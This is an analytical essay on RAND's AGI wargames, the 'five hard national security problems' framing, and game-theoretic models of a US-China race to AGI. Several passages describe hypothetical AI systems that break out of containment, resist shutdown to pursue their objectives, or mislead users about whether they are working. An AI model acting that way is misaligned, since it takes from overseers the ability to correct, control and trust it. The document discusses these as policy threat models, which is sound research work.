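# AGI wargames and national security exercises as ways of conveying frontier AI risk

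## What an AGI wargame is and what it is supposed to achieve

An AGI wargame is a structured simulation in which people play assigned roles, usually as senior officials, and decide how to respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of these simulations.

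*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one such wargame, in which the players act as the Principals Committee, the US cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the President. A cyberattack has hit the country, and nobody can tell them who launched it. They argue about whether China or terrorists are responsible and how to respond. The facilitator then moves the scenario forward a week, and a briefer tells them that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason. The players must now advise the President on an opponent that has no government and does not communicate.

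"AGI" has no settled definition. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which opened a RAND newsletter on the subject, Mitre and Predd describe it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Smith and colleagues note that other definitions depend on how quickly a system could pass the human level. Exercise designers often leave the definition open, and they can do so because players need to know what the AI in the scenario has done more than what class of system it belongs to.

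Loss of control here means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. This excludes a faulty system that an engineer can switch off, which is a malfunction, and an AI cyberweapon that obeys a foreign general, which is dangerous but under someone's control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on remedies outside the model itself: the setting where people deploy it, the means it has there of affecting the world, and the permissions they give it.

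### Games, tabletop exercises and scenario papers

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires that players in a wargame make decisions, meet resistance and respond to the consequences. The resistance may come from an opposing team, scripted events, scarce resources or poor information. An expert, a set of rules, a computer model or consensus among the players can determine the consequences, a process called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts more emphasis on the opponent and describes a process of adversarial challenge, usually with an umpire.

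A tabletop exercise is looser than a game. In *Exercise Types*, the State of Tennessee's guide to emergency exercises, a tabletop facilitator introduces problems one at a time, often as prewritten messages, and the players talk them through. In the same guide, a game often has two or more teams competing under rules.

Suppose the players order the country's data centers to shut down. In a game with opposing teams, an umpire or a die roll determines whether the shutdown works, the team playing China may interpret it as preparation for war and respond, and the next turn starts from the resulting situation. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator notes the order and moves on to a second briefing written in advance. RAND's AGI exercises are tabletop exercises in this sense, although RAND also calls them games. NATO's handbook includes facilitated discussion without formal adjudication, which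 it calls a seminar game, but it says players should still face the consequences of their decisions, and they face few when the second turn is fixed.

The difference limits what players can learn. In a tabletop exercise, loss of control is part of the briefing, so players can practice responding to it but cannot find out that their own earlier decisions caused it. And if nobody plays China, China cannot refuse an offer of help.

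A scenario paper describes possible futures and what they might mean for policy, but its readers don't act them out as players would. Scenario papers and exercises inform each other. For example, the Canadian think tank CIGI based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

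### Where the Day After format came from

RAND's AGI exercises descend from a method its researchers developed for exercises about nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports four series of exercises for the US Air Force, with 239 participants. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the President. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear status quo, moved to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon, and then went back months or years to "the day before" to ask which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. At each step, the group wrote the President a decision memo.

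Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power, but rejected it. Individual games might have developed quite differently, making the players' strategies hard to compare, and running them would have distracted the researchers from observing. The designers therefore accepted the lack of an opposing team in Day After exercises to keep the results comparable. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would suggest a precision they could not claim. They disclaimed any statistical relevance for their findings but thought they had found the main schools of thought in Washington, a more modest claim that is probably fair.

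Their first scenario already concerned a loss of control, but of a different kind. Moscow loses its central hold on the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and several nuclear commands appear. The groups discussed three outcomes: Russia could take all the weapons, the former republics could control them jointly, or some of the republics could become nuclear powers themselves. In all three, one or more states end up controlling the arsenal. That is a reasonable assumption for warheads, which do nothing until somebody uses them, but a poor one for software that acts and spreads by itself. An official trained on the older problem could easily carry the assumption over.

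In 1995 RAND used the format for information warfare, roughly the use of attacks on computer networks and other information systems as a weapon. The Pentagon wanted a framework for a subject that was new and, for most policymakers, technically hard. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe a single scenario, set around the year 2000, in which Iran tries to bring down the Saudi monarchy and attacks Saudi and American information systems as US forces deploy. According to the summary, they ran it six times in five months, but their table of sessions lists seven dates, the first two with RAND's own staff. More than 170 people took part, including four-star officers and chief executives. The team kept revising the scenario between runs, strengthening the network attacks and reducing the conventional fighting.

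They had considered other scenarios, including a Chinese move on Taiwan and a Russian crime syndicate trying to divert nuclear material to Iran. They chose the Gulf largely because senior players would find it credible and already knew the region. The choice was sensible, but it also meant that the problem centered on a hostile state before play began.

In the 1995 series, players' views of the threat ranged from "not a problem" to the fear that a few clever people could bring the country to its knees, and the consensus in most groups moved toward the graver end over the course of an exercise. In a shorter brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, Molander and colleagues wrote that players took the danger far more seriously the more they learned and argued about it. Learning may explain the shift, but the designers admit to having packed the high-end versions of the threats they came across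 into one short crisis, and they report no comparison group that spent the same hours reading a sober briefing. Their conclusion rests on their impression of the players, and they add that their own views shifted in the same direction.

### What a game can find out

The case for AGI wargames is that they can help analysts who do not know which factors matter or how those factors interact. Smith and colleagues argue that such analysts can put knowledgeable people inside a version of the problem and learn from what they decide and discuss. If every group gets stuck because it lacks the same fact, that fact is probably important. Smith and colleagues also think Washington is more likely to make AGI policy in response to crises than ahead of them, so their exercises start with the crisis already under way. They may well be right, but this choice tilts the exercises toward emergency response and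 away from earlier, duller work, such as the safety cultures and secure design that Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

AGI wargames can provide evidence about what participants ask for, what they assume and where they disagree, but they do not produce forecasts. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. The designers wrote the rogue AI into the second turn, so even if forty groups encounter it there, the chance of a real one remains just as uncertain. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, makes the general point that games can show how and why an outcome came about, but not that it will happen. Even the evidence about participants needs checking by other means, and a game designer writing in War on the Rocks,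 a national security outlet, recommends planning the follow-up analysis before the game.

### Finding gaps, teaching and persuading

People run these exercises for different reasons, and it is easy to let one kind of success stand in for another.

Finding gaps in preparedness is the easiest aim to check. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Doubters could check the result by counting ships. RAND's AGI exercises share this aim. Their stated research questions are which issues players struggled to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans somebody ought to write. If players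 look for a plan and the government has none, the gap is real even if the scenario is unlikely. However, the exercise cannot show whether the plan they want would work.

A wargame needs a more accurate scenario if it is meant to teach. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its games had rehearsed the Pacific war so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. But the Navy had also run live exercises and used the results to correct the rules of its games. Smith and colleagues describe no such check, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what a loss of control would look like.

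Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, has been cited in support of gaming poorly understood problems, but his support is more qualified than the citation suggests. In *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, Parson (1996) argued that a game meant to instruct decision makers presumes that its structure contains true, important and fairly lasting insights, and that other factors, which the players understand better than the analysts do, will not outweigh those insights in practice. This is a serious difficulty for AGI wargames, which are played because nobody knows the structure of the problem. Parson saw more promise in games that provoke new ideas, where the players have the standing to tell the designers that the scenario is wrong, and he thought a critical discussion afterward was essential.

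An exercise might teach useful habits, such as knowing whom to call, what to ask first and how to act before the cause is clear, even if it teaches no facts about AGI. Girven, writing about RAND's exercises, calls preparedness a discipline that people must practice in advance. This is the most defensible version of the claim that exercises teach, though someone would still have to show that the habits last.

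Persuasion is the aim organizers are least likely to announce. RAND speaks of anticipating risks, testing strategies and improving readiness. Yet Mitre and Predd argue that a country which assumes AGI will not come risks being "intellectually bankrupt" if it does, and an exercise asks its players to assume for a couple of hours that it does. A player who leaves alarmed may have understood something or may only have sat through a frightening story, and an observer cannot tell which. Persuasion can still be useful. Grierson's findings changed British mobilization plans partly because one of the game's architects got them raised in Parliament. But in that case the ships were the evidence, and the game only drew attention to them.

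The UK Ministry of Defence repeats advice from 1966 that a wargame designer should choose one main purpose, either giving players experience or gathering information from their decisions. An AGI exercise that tries to do both, and perhaps also to warn people about AI risk, needs separate evidence that it achieves each purpose.

### Two questions, and what would count as an answer

Do the exercises teach officials enough about how people could lose control of AI to ask useful questions in a real meeting? Those questions include who deployed the system, what access it has, who can withdraw that access, and how anyone would know the withdrawal had worked. And do the exercises turn every scenario into a contest between states, treating AI danger mainly as what a rival state might do with AI or gain by having it first?

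An account of AI risk can include both accidents and national competition. RAND (2026), in a paper on AI incidents, takes accidents and contagion seriously as lasting harms of advanced AI and also describes national competition as a "pentathlon" of five races. States do compete, and sometimes the attacker will be a state. But it is a problem if players can imagine only a rival as the cause, because the usual responses to a rival, such as speed, secrecy and retaliation, can make an uncontrolled system harder to contain.

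The first sign to look for is whom the players name as the threat, but this is informative only when the scenario leaves the cause open. If the briefing blames China, players who blame China are only repeating what they were told. There is reason to expect a familiar answer whatever the briefing says, because Molander and colleagues found that players in 1995 responded most easily with what they already knew.

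The responses players choose are harder to dismiss as evidence of whether they think they face a state or an AI that nobody controls. Moving forces toward Taiwan is a response to a state, while isolating infected networks and capturing a copy of the AI for study at least fit an uncontrolled AI. Stronger defenses for power and water plants make sense in either case, so they reveal little. Cooperation is also informative, especially with a rival government. It is stronger evidence in a game, where another team can refuse, than in a discussion, where players can simply say they want it.

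Changes in belief are the hardest to establish. To test for them well, researchers would ask players the same questions before the game, after it and again some months later, and compare their answers with those of a similar group that covered the same material without playing. The questions would also cover how players think control of AI could fail, since a player can come away much more worried about AI and still think the whole danger comes from China.

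## The framing papers: AGI as five national security problems

Before running an AGI crisis exercise for officials, somebody has to decide what kind of problem AGI is. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND did much of that work in a February 2025 paper that sorts the dangers into five national security problems. The paper came out of an initiative that began in December 2023 and that they say addresses one key question: how should the US government respond if AGI emerges? That is a fair question for an organization that advises Washington, and it also means the paper treats every danger as something that could happen to the United States.

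In March 2025 Mitre presented the five problems to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on the paper of the same title. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre did not say who would be using the programmers or for what purpose, and the right response depends almost entirely on that.

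### Who threatens whom

A wonder weapon is a capability that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defenses that one strike would disable the enemy's means of striking back. He calls this "a splendid first cyber strike", adapting a phrase from nuclear strategy. In this problem, one state threatens another with AI that works as its owner intends.

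Systemic shifts happen more slowly, as American, allied and rival militaries adopt AGI at scale. This could change whether forces can hide from enemy sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralize or delegate decisions. The threat again comes from other states, but the advantage goes to the state that adapts best. Mitre cites the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first.

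If adoption matters more than being first, a country could reach AGI second and still come out ahead. If a wonder weapon is possible, though, that country might never get the chance. Nobody knows which is right, so it is reasonable for Mitre to list both, but they call for different policies. Preparing for a wonder weapon means racing to AGI, while preparing for systemic shifts means years of procurement reform and training.

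Empowered nonexperts are dangerous people who may have no state behind them. Mitre imagines AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make something like virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, but adds that AI agents might carry out some of the steps themselves. In this scenario the AI still obeys its user, but the user is the wrong person, and every government is a potential victim.

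The AI itself is the threat in only one of the five problems, artificial entities. Mitre's example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of the environment meant to contain it and acts across cyberspace. Its behavior might conflict with the intentions of its designers or operators, which AI researchers call misalignment. In the extreme case, which he calls loss of control, the system resists shutdown because staying on helps it pursue its objectives. It resists its own operators first, so it matters little which country they live in.

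The last problem, instability, could arise even if no one ever builds AGI. As nations and companies race to build it, a government that believes a rival is about to succeed might strike first or begin an arms buildup, even if that belief is mistaken. Mitre compares this to the miscalculations people feared during the Cold War. Although he includes companies in the race, the harm he describes is conflict between states.

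Three of the problems (wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability) stem from rivalry between states, one from malicious nonexperts and one from uncontrolled AI. This count alone proves little, because a reader could weigh all five equally or decide that one matters more than the other four combined.

### Loss of control as one item among five

The list likely helps officials see loss of control as part of their job. Mitre gives it about as many words as systemic shifts or instability. He describes it without mentioning machine learning, as something moving through networks that the military already defends. He also proposes the five problems as a rubric for judging the next National Defense Strategy. A strategy that omitted artificial entities would fail one of the five tests, and a Senate staffer could point that out without knowing how a model works.

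The description has drawbacks, though. Mitre says that such an AGI could count as "an independent actor on the global stage", which is how students of international relations talk about states. An official who hears "actor" will ask what it wants, what it can do and how to deter it. Those questions are more useful for a state like Iran than for a system that a company deployed last month, where it would be better to ask what the system has access to. The emphasis on resisting shutdown also leaves out systems that could be beyond anyone's control without resisting anything, because copies of them are running on more machines than anyone can find.

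A list also separates problems that may cause one another. A government that rushes to beat a rival to a wonder weapon may skip the tests that would have caught a misaligned system, and secrecy may keep outside researchers from noticing what the tests missed. In a June 2025 talk for SMA, a US defense research program, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the problems could make another worse, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). But a general warning that the problems interact is easy to agree with and then ignore, and it would be more persuasive with an example in which the American effort to win causes the loss of control.

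In the shorter video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre still mentions an AGI breaking out of the box but leaves out misalignment and resistance to shutdown, so viewers learn that it might escape but not why it would do harm. He then says the government should understand the technology, look for military uses, and prepare for contingencies, including a loss of control and a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead". He includes "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" among the military uses to look for, although such a weapon headed the list of dangers.

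The list makes it easy to see loss of control as an emergency that deves a plan, just as a Chinese breakthrough does. It does much less to present loss of control as something the government's own choices might cause.

### What the hearing put first

Mitre was speaking at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. The official record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists two other witnesses, the heads of public-sector business at the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere. Given that title and those witnesses, the discussion was always likely to favor getting AI into the Defense Department faster.

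Most of the coverage also emphasized faster adoption of AI. Weber (2025), in *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence*, reported for the trade outlet Inside Cybersecurity on ways to speed up the department's use of AI against Chinese cyberattacks. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, listed the urgency of adopting AI to compete with China first among its highlights. It reported that China had pulled ahead in accumulating data and caught up in algorithms, while the United States still led in computing capacity.

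The Washington Times (2025) gave Mitre more space and opened with the "wonder weapons" that Congress should prepare for. It later quoted his account of an AGI beyond human control, explained misalignment in his words and described resistance to shutdown as a nightmare scenario. It also reported that OpenAI had set up a team in 2023 to keep AI from going rogue. The article included loss of control but left out malicious nonexperts and the race as a source of war, which is some evidence that loss of control is easy to convey to general readers. It also quoted the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Mike Rounds, on the need to "outpace our adversaries in the cyber domain".

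Three outlets are a small sample, and headlines are poor evidence of what senators took away. Still, reporters thought the rogue AI in Mitre's testimony was worth repeating. But the policy under discussion at the hearing was rapid adoption, and nobody there treated the risk of an uncontrolled AI as a reason to change it.

### Eight futures and where control fits in them

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino continued RAND's work on the five problems by examining the incentives each one gives the United States and China for conflict, competition and cooperation. According to RAND's newsletter, they concluded that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes neither wants, but that it would require deliberate diplomacy.

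Considering the problems separately is an improvement because countries that are rivals on one may face a shared threat in another. A wonder weapon is worth most to a country whose opponent lacks one. A homemade pathogen or a self-spreading AI threatens China as much as the United States, and each has reason to want the other to contain it. Cooperation is still hard, because a government that explains how it would detect a rogue AI may reveal what its own systems can do.

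For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. The scenarios differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI and in what happens to national power as a result.

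| Effect on national power | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Empowers the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Empowers US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Disempowers both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The interviewees disliked a simple choice between America winning and losing, so the table includes a row in which everyone loses power. In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI is cheap and widely available, and risk-tolerant groups deploy systems that nobody has tested properly. Some of those systems damage critical infrastructure or mislead users about whether the systems are working. This is a loss of control by any reasonable definition, but the table classifies the scenario by its effect on the power of states.

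In The Corked Bottle, an AI malfunction damages infrastructure badly enough to frighten the world into a treaty, with international monitoring of data centers. The United States and China both sign it but secretly continue developing AGI, while watching each other for suspicious jumps in science or economic growth. Pavel and colleagues write that the underlying rivalry has not changed and call the result a prisoner's dilemma. They may be right about how the two governments would behave, but the scenario moves quickly from the accident to cheating on the treaty, so readers learn little about what went wrong with the AI or whether anyone fixed it.

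The table does not show that both futures that empower the United States assume developers succeed in aligning AGI with human intentions. In discussing the coalition of democracies, Pavel and colleagues call this a significant assumption and say that AGI could pose a large risk to the United States if it proves wrong. Which country gains from AGI therefore depends first on whether anyone controls it.

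### The race written as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the argument as a simple game. Two countries each choose a pace of development once, without knowing the other's choice. The accelerated pace leaves less room for reducing risk than the baseline pace. Exactly one country will build AGI. It receives a payoff A, and the other, which can only adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

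A, B and c together cover all five of Mitre's problems. The advantages from a wonder weapon and from systemic shifts are part of the gap between A and B, and misuse, uncontrolled AI and great-power instability are part of c.

If the rival stays at baseline, a country expects 0.5A + 0.5B if it also stays there and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates. Accelerating therefore changes its expected value by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part, G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the expected gain from pulling ahead. In this case, the country does better by accelerating only if G is greater than c.

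If the rival accelerates, holding back yields xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The cost cancels, leaving a gain of G from racing. This gain is positive as long as A is greater than B, so the country should always race too.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that G is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is larger.

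| What the countries do | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It races, the rival does not | 77 | 62 |
| The rival races, it does not | 53 | 38 |
| Both race | 65 | 50 |

When c is 5, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does (77 rather than 70 if the rival shows restraint, 65 rather than 53 if it races), so both race and get 65 when they could have had 70. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians developed at RAND in 1950. When c is 20, each country does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is restraint (70 rather than 62) or racing (50 rather than 38). Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and restraint is better for both countries, but which outcome they get depends on what each believes about the other.

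The study's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but the coordination game is the other half of its result, and the more hopeful one. Abraham and colleagues conclude that if both governments come to believe the risks exceed the first-mover advantage, they have reason to cooperate, but they also need ways to verify what the other is doing.

In the model, a country whose rival is racing bears the cost of loss of control, c, whether or not it races too. The advice to race would therefore hold even if c stood for human extinction. This follows from the assumption that one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. A second racer probably does add danger, if only because either of two hurried projects could fail. If it adds a further cost d, the gain from joining the race is G − d, and when d is greater than G, a country should hold back even if its rival does not. With c at 20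 and d at 15, two racers would receive 35 each, while a country that let its rival race alone would receive 38.

The model has a similar problem with the prize. The winner of a reckless race receives A and then loses c, as if it still owned the benefits of a system it could not control. If racing makes it likely that nobody controls the result, racing should shrink A as well. Abraham and colleagues list both points among the assumptions that future work could change, and say it could also add private firms, unequal payoffs and governments that see the risks differently. They call the model "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but because they chose two states as the only players, AI enters the model only as a loss at the end.

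They also let the game run over many rounds. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C the return a country earns in such a round when both stay at baseline, and F what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps it, mutual restraint is stable when ((1 − p)/p)(G − c) is less than C − F. With G at 12 and c at 5, C must exceed F by more than about 0.8 if p is 90 percent, and by more than 7 if p is 50 percent. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, so persuading governments that AGI may be close could make them less likely to hold back.

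Repetition does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China, and its basic game ends in mutual sabotage. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first each make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds the dangers both sides share, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both studies, these shared dangers can give rivals a reason to stop racing, so a briefing that leaves them to the end holds back the best argument for cooperation.

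### Planning for something other than victory

By 2026, some RAND strategists were moving away from the idea of winning the race to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states race all-out because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These measures are meant to make coming second survivable and a first strike less tempting.

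Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has a similar worry about what happens if Washington or Beijing thinks the other is close to a breakthrough. He recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. These are attractive ideas for preventing a war over AI, but they offer less against an AI that nobody controls, except where resilience (spare capacity, well-defended networks) would limit the damage from either.

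Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the language of competition but argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. This may be the easiest way to persuade an official who thinks in terms of rivals to support safety. Its weakness is that an official who accepts a precaution only as a way to win has no reason to keep it if it slows the country down and brings no advantage over China.

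*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the original list. It names two things humanity needs to benefit from AI. One is an environment in which people and AI systems coexist and people keep meaningful agency. The other is a global security architecture that keeps competing states stable enough for anyone to build that environment. The original list, which Predd helped write in 2025, included uncontrolled AI as one of five problems. The 2026 paper makes human control the goal and treats managing the rivalry between states as a means to it.

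Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai described the paper's central challenge as a struggle to preserve humanity's ability to direct its own path. A single commentary is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it suggests that a Chinese reader can find common cause more easily with a paper about human agency than with one about wonder weapons.

### Whether talk of a race helps cause one

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Tegmark (2024) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that this would be a "suicide race", because it does not matter who builds AGI first if nobody can control it.

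Critics of race rhetoric can also argue that describing a race can help start one. Officials in each country decide how fast to go partly by judging what the other will do, based on its speeches, budgets and strategy papers. When Washington announces that it is racing, Beijing has reason to speed up, and doing so confirms that there is a race. Everyone involved can be sincere, and the analysts who warned of a race will appear to have been right, even though their warnings may have helped cause it.

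In the coordination game, let q be the probability that a country assigns to its rival racing. Racing is then the better choice when G is greater than (1 − q)c. With G at 12 and c at 20, that means when q is above 40 percent. A government that puts the chance of a Chinese sprint at 30 percent should hold back, but it should race if its advisers persuade it that the chance is 50 percent, even though nothing about AI has changed. Talk of wonder weapons can also raise the value that officials place on the prize, A. If A rises from 100 to 160, G rises to 24, which exceeds c, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

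Some evidence suggests that describing the competition as a race is at least too simple. Panelists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating it as a symmetric race toward AGI, because American firms emphasize breakthroughs at the frontier while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Abraham and colleagues mention the same possible difference as a limitation of their model. If the difference is real, China has been competing with different priorities, and an American sprint toward AGI might persuade it to change them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach also threatens progress toward a global framework for AI safety.

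The critique is weakest on causation. Companies had commercial reasons to hurry before any strategist described their work as a race, and Abraham and colleagues cite Sergey Brin urging Google's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more than a year before RAND's initiative began. Chinese planners probably learn more from those restrictions than from a think tank's metaphor. And if the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma, changing the vocabulary will not help, because each side should race regardless of what it believes about the other.

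Defenders of the framing can argue that officials have to plan for a rivalry that already exists. Without claiming to know how fast AI will advance, RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that events could force decisions on Washington within the decade and that leaders should work out the trade-offs beforehand. A government that refused to think about a Chinese lead for fear of encouraging a race would be poorly prepared if China pulled ahead.

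This is a good reason to plan, and it applies equally to an AI that escapes its operators, but it does not settle how to describe the rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller take the Chinese threat seriously without telling anyone to win, so planning does not require race rhetoric. The critics' argument about emphasis is stronger than their argument about causation. A briefing that opens with the decisive weapon makes winning look more valuable, and if it leaves the shared danger for later, officials may have made up their minds before they hear about it. Whoever writes the opening page of an AGI exercise also has to choose which to present first.

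## How RAND runs its exercises, and what players did when China was the threat

RAND designed its Day After AGI exercises to be easy for busy officials to attend. A session lasts two hours, takes 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. Smith and colleagues, who describe the procedure in their report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, wanted to run each scenario many times with different kinds of people, because nobody knows whose experience will matter for AGI. The drawback is that players who know little about AI have to learn about it during the session, mostly from a briefing on an invented crisis.

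### A session from start to finish

The facilitator opens the meeting as the National Security Advisor, the White House official who convenes the Principals Committee, and the players act as its other members. RAND asks only for light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to stick to them or imitate anyone who has held the job. In some sessions, players have no roles and draw on their own experience.

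The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose this short interval because AI is improving so quickly. They also tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have barely changed unless the briefing says otherwise, which is somewhat at odds with their reason for the short interval. The assumption keeps players from using their two hours to argue about what next year will look like, but it also brings today's rivalry with China into every scenario, including those about something else.

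In the first turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. The exercise designers write the list of options, so players don't have to invent their own. Players receive the list as if from their fictional staffs, because real cabinet members usually get courses of action from their staffs.

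The list is realistic, but a designer can easily influence the result through it without noticing. Suppose it contains three military moves and one phone call to Beijing. A player who chooses a military move from that list has revealed less than one who proposes the call when their list doesn't include it. To interpret what players recommended, a reader therefore needs to know which options their staffs gave them.

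In the second turn, an expert briefs the players again. The crisis has usually got worse by then, though sometimes it has only taken an unexpected direction. Players discuss what to do now and, at the end, look back at their first recommendations. Some sessions add backcasting, where players ask what could have prevented the crisis, as in the "day before" step of RAND's nuclear exercises.

For loss of control, backcasting may be the most valuable part of the session, because officials have few good choices once a system has spread through the world's networks, while the company that built it had many before then. Unfortunately, this step is optional, but a two-hour session with 16 players gives each only seven and a half minutes to speak, even without briefings.

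### Fifty-two runs, then hundreds

Girven reported that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players per session, which fits the design. Each scenario was run about six times on average, though RAND may not have spread the runs evenly.

By mid-2026, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI said on its web page that it had run "hundreds" of simulations. If that means at least 200 and both figures count the same thing, RAND went from about one session a week to about four. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, and RAND also runs it for companies, academics and international partners, so growth that fast is possible. But "hundreds" may also include other kinds of simulation.

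The findings rest on small samples. RAND's reports cover six runs each of Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, and four of Robot Insurgency. A larger report by Shenk, Girven and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, but it combines two scenarios. Players in the same room also don't answer independently. If a former deputy secretary declares early on that the country is at war, others are likely to adjust what they say. Six runs with about 13 players each are therefore closer to six observations than to eighty.

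Many of the players are not officials. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one group of 12 included only one current or former official. To find officials for those runs, RAND started with offices that worked on AI or that AGI might affect. It then added people whom invitees or its own experts recommended, and some who had already shown an interest in AI. Officials who accept an invitation probably take AGI more seriously than colleagues who decline, so the exercises may overstate how worried officials are about it.

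### From notes to findings

A notetaker records each discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the sessions later compare the notes from different runs to identify key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgment that the players' recommendations depended on, such as whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. A capability is something players wished the government already had, for example a way to check quickly whether a company has built what it claims. A playbook is a plan that somebody should write and test before the crisis, such as one for how the government would work with a company whose technology had suddenly become a national security concern.

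Notetakers record both what players ask for and what their discussion implies they need, and identifying the implied needs depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. If players argue for ten minutes about whether a Chinese AI program can meet its deadline, one analyst might infer that they need better intelligence on Chinese data centers, while another might infer that they need regular contact with Chinese scientists. Both interpretations are fair, but they lead to different policies.

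Smith and colleagues acknowledge that RAND analysts identified the key issues by watching the sessions and rereading the notes. They do not describe a second team sorting the same notes independently, which would be an easy way to find out how much the results depend on who does the sorting. The counts can also be imprecise. In the November 2026 report, players "across nearly every game" warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, but that phrase could mean two players per game or ten.

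The designers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. So if the fourth group behaved differently from the first, the reason could be the players or the changes to the scenario and its options.

Other limits come from the format itself. There is no opposing team, so players never find out how Beijing would respond to their recommendations. RAND does not measure players' beliefs before and after a session, so it cannot say whether they changed their minds. There is also no comparison group that faces the same crisis with a different culprit. Girven writes that the exercises bring out, among other things, "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". Finding that out would require a measure of decision quality and some sessions in which technology moves more slowly, but the published procedure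 includes neither.

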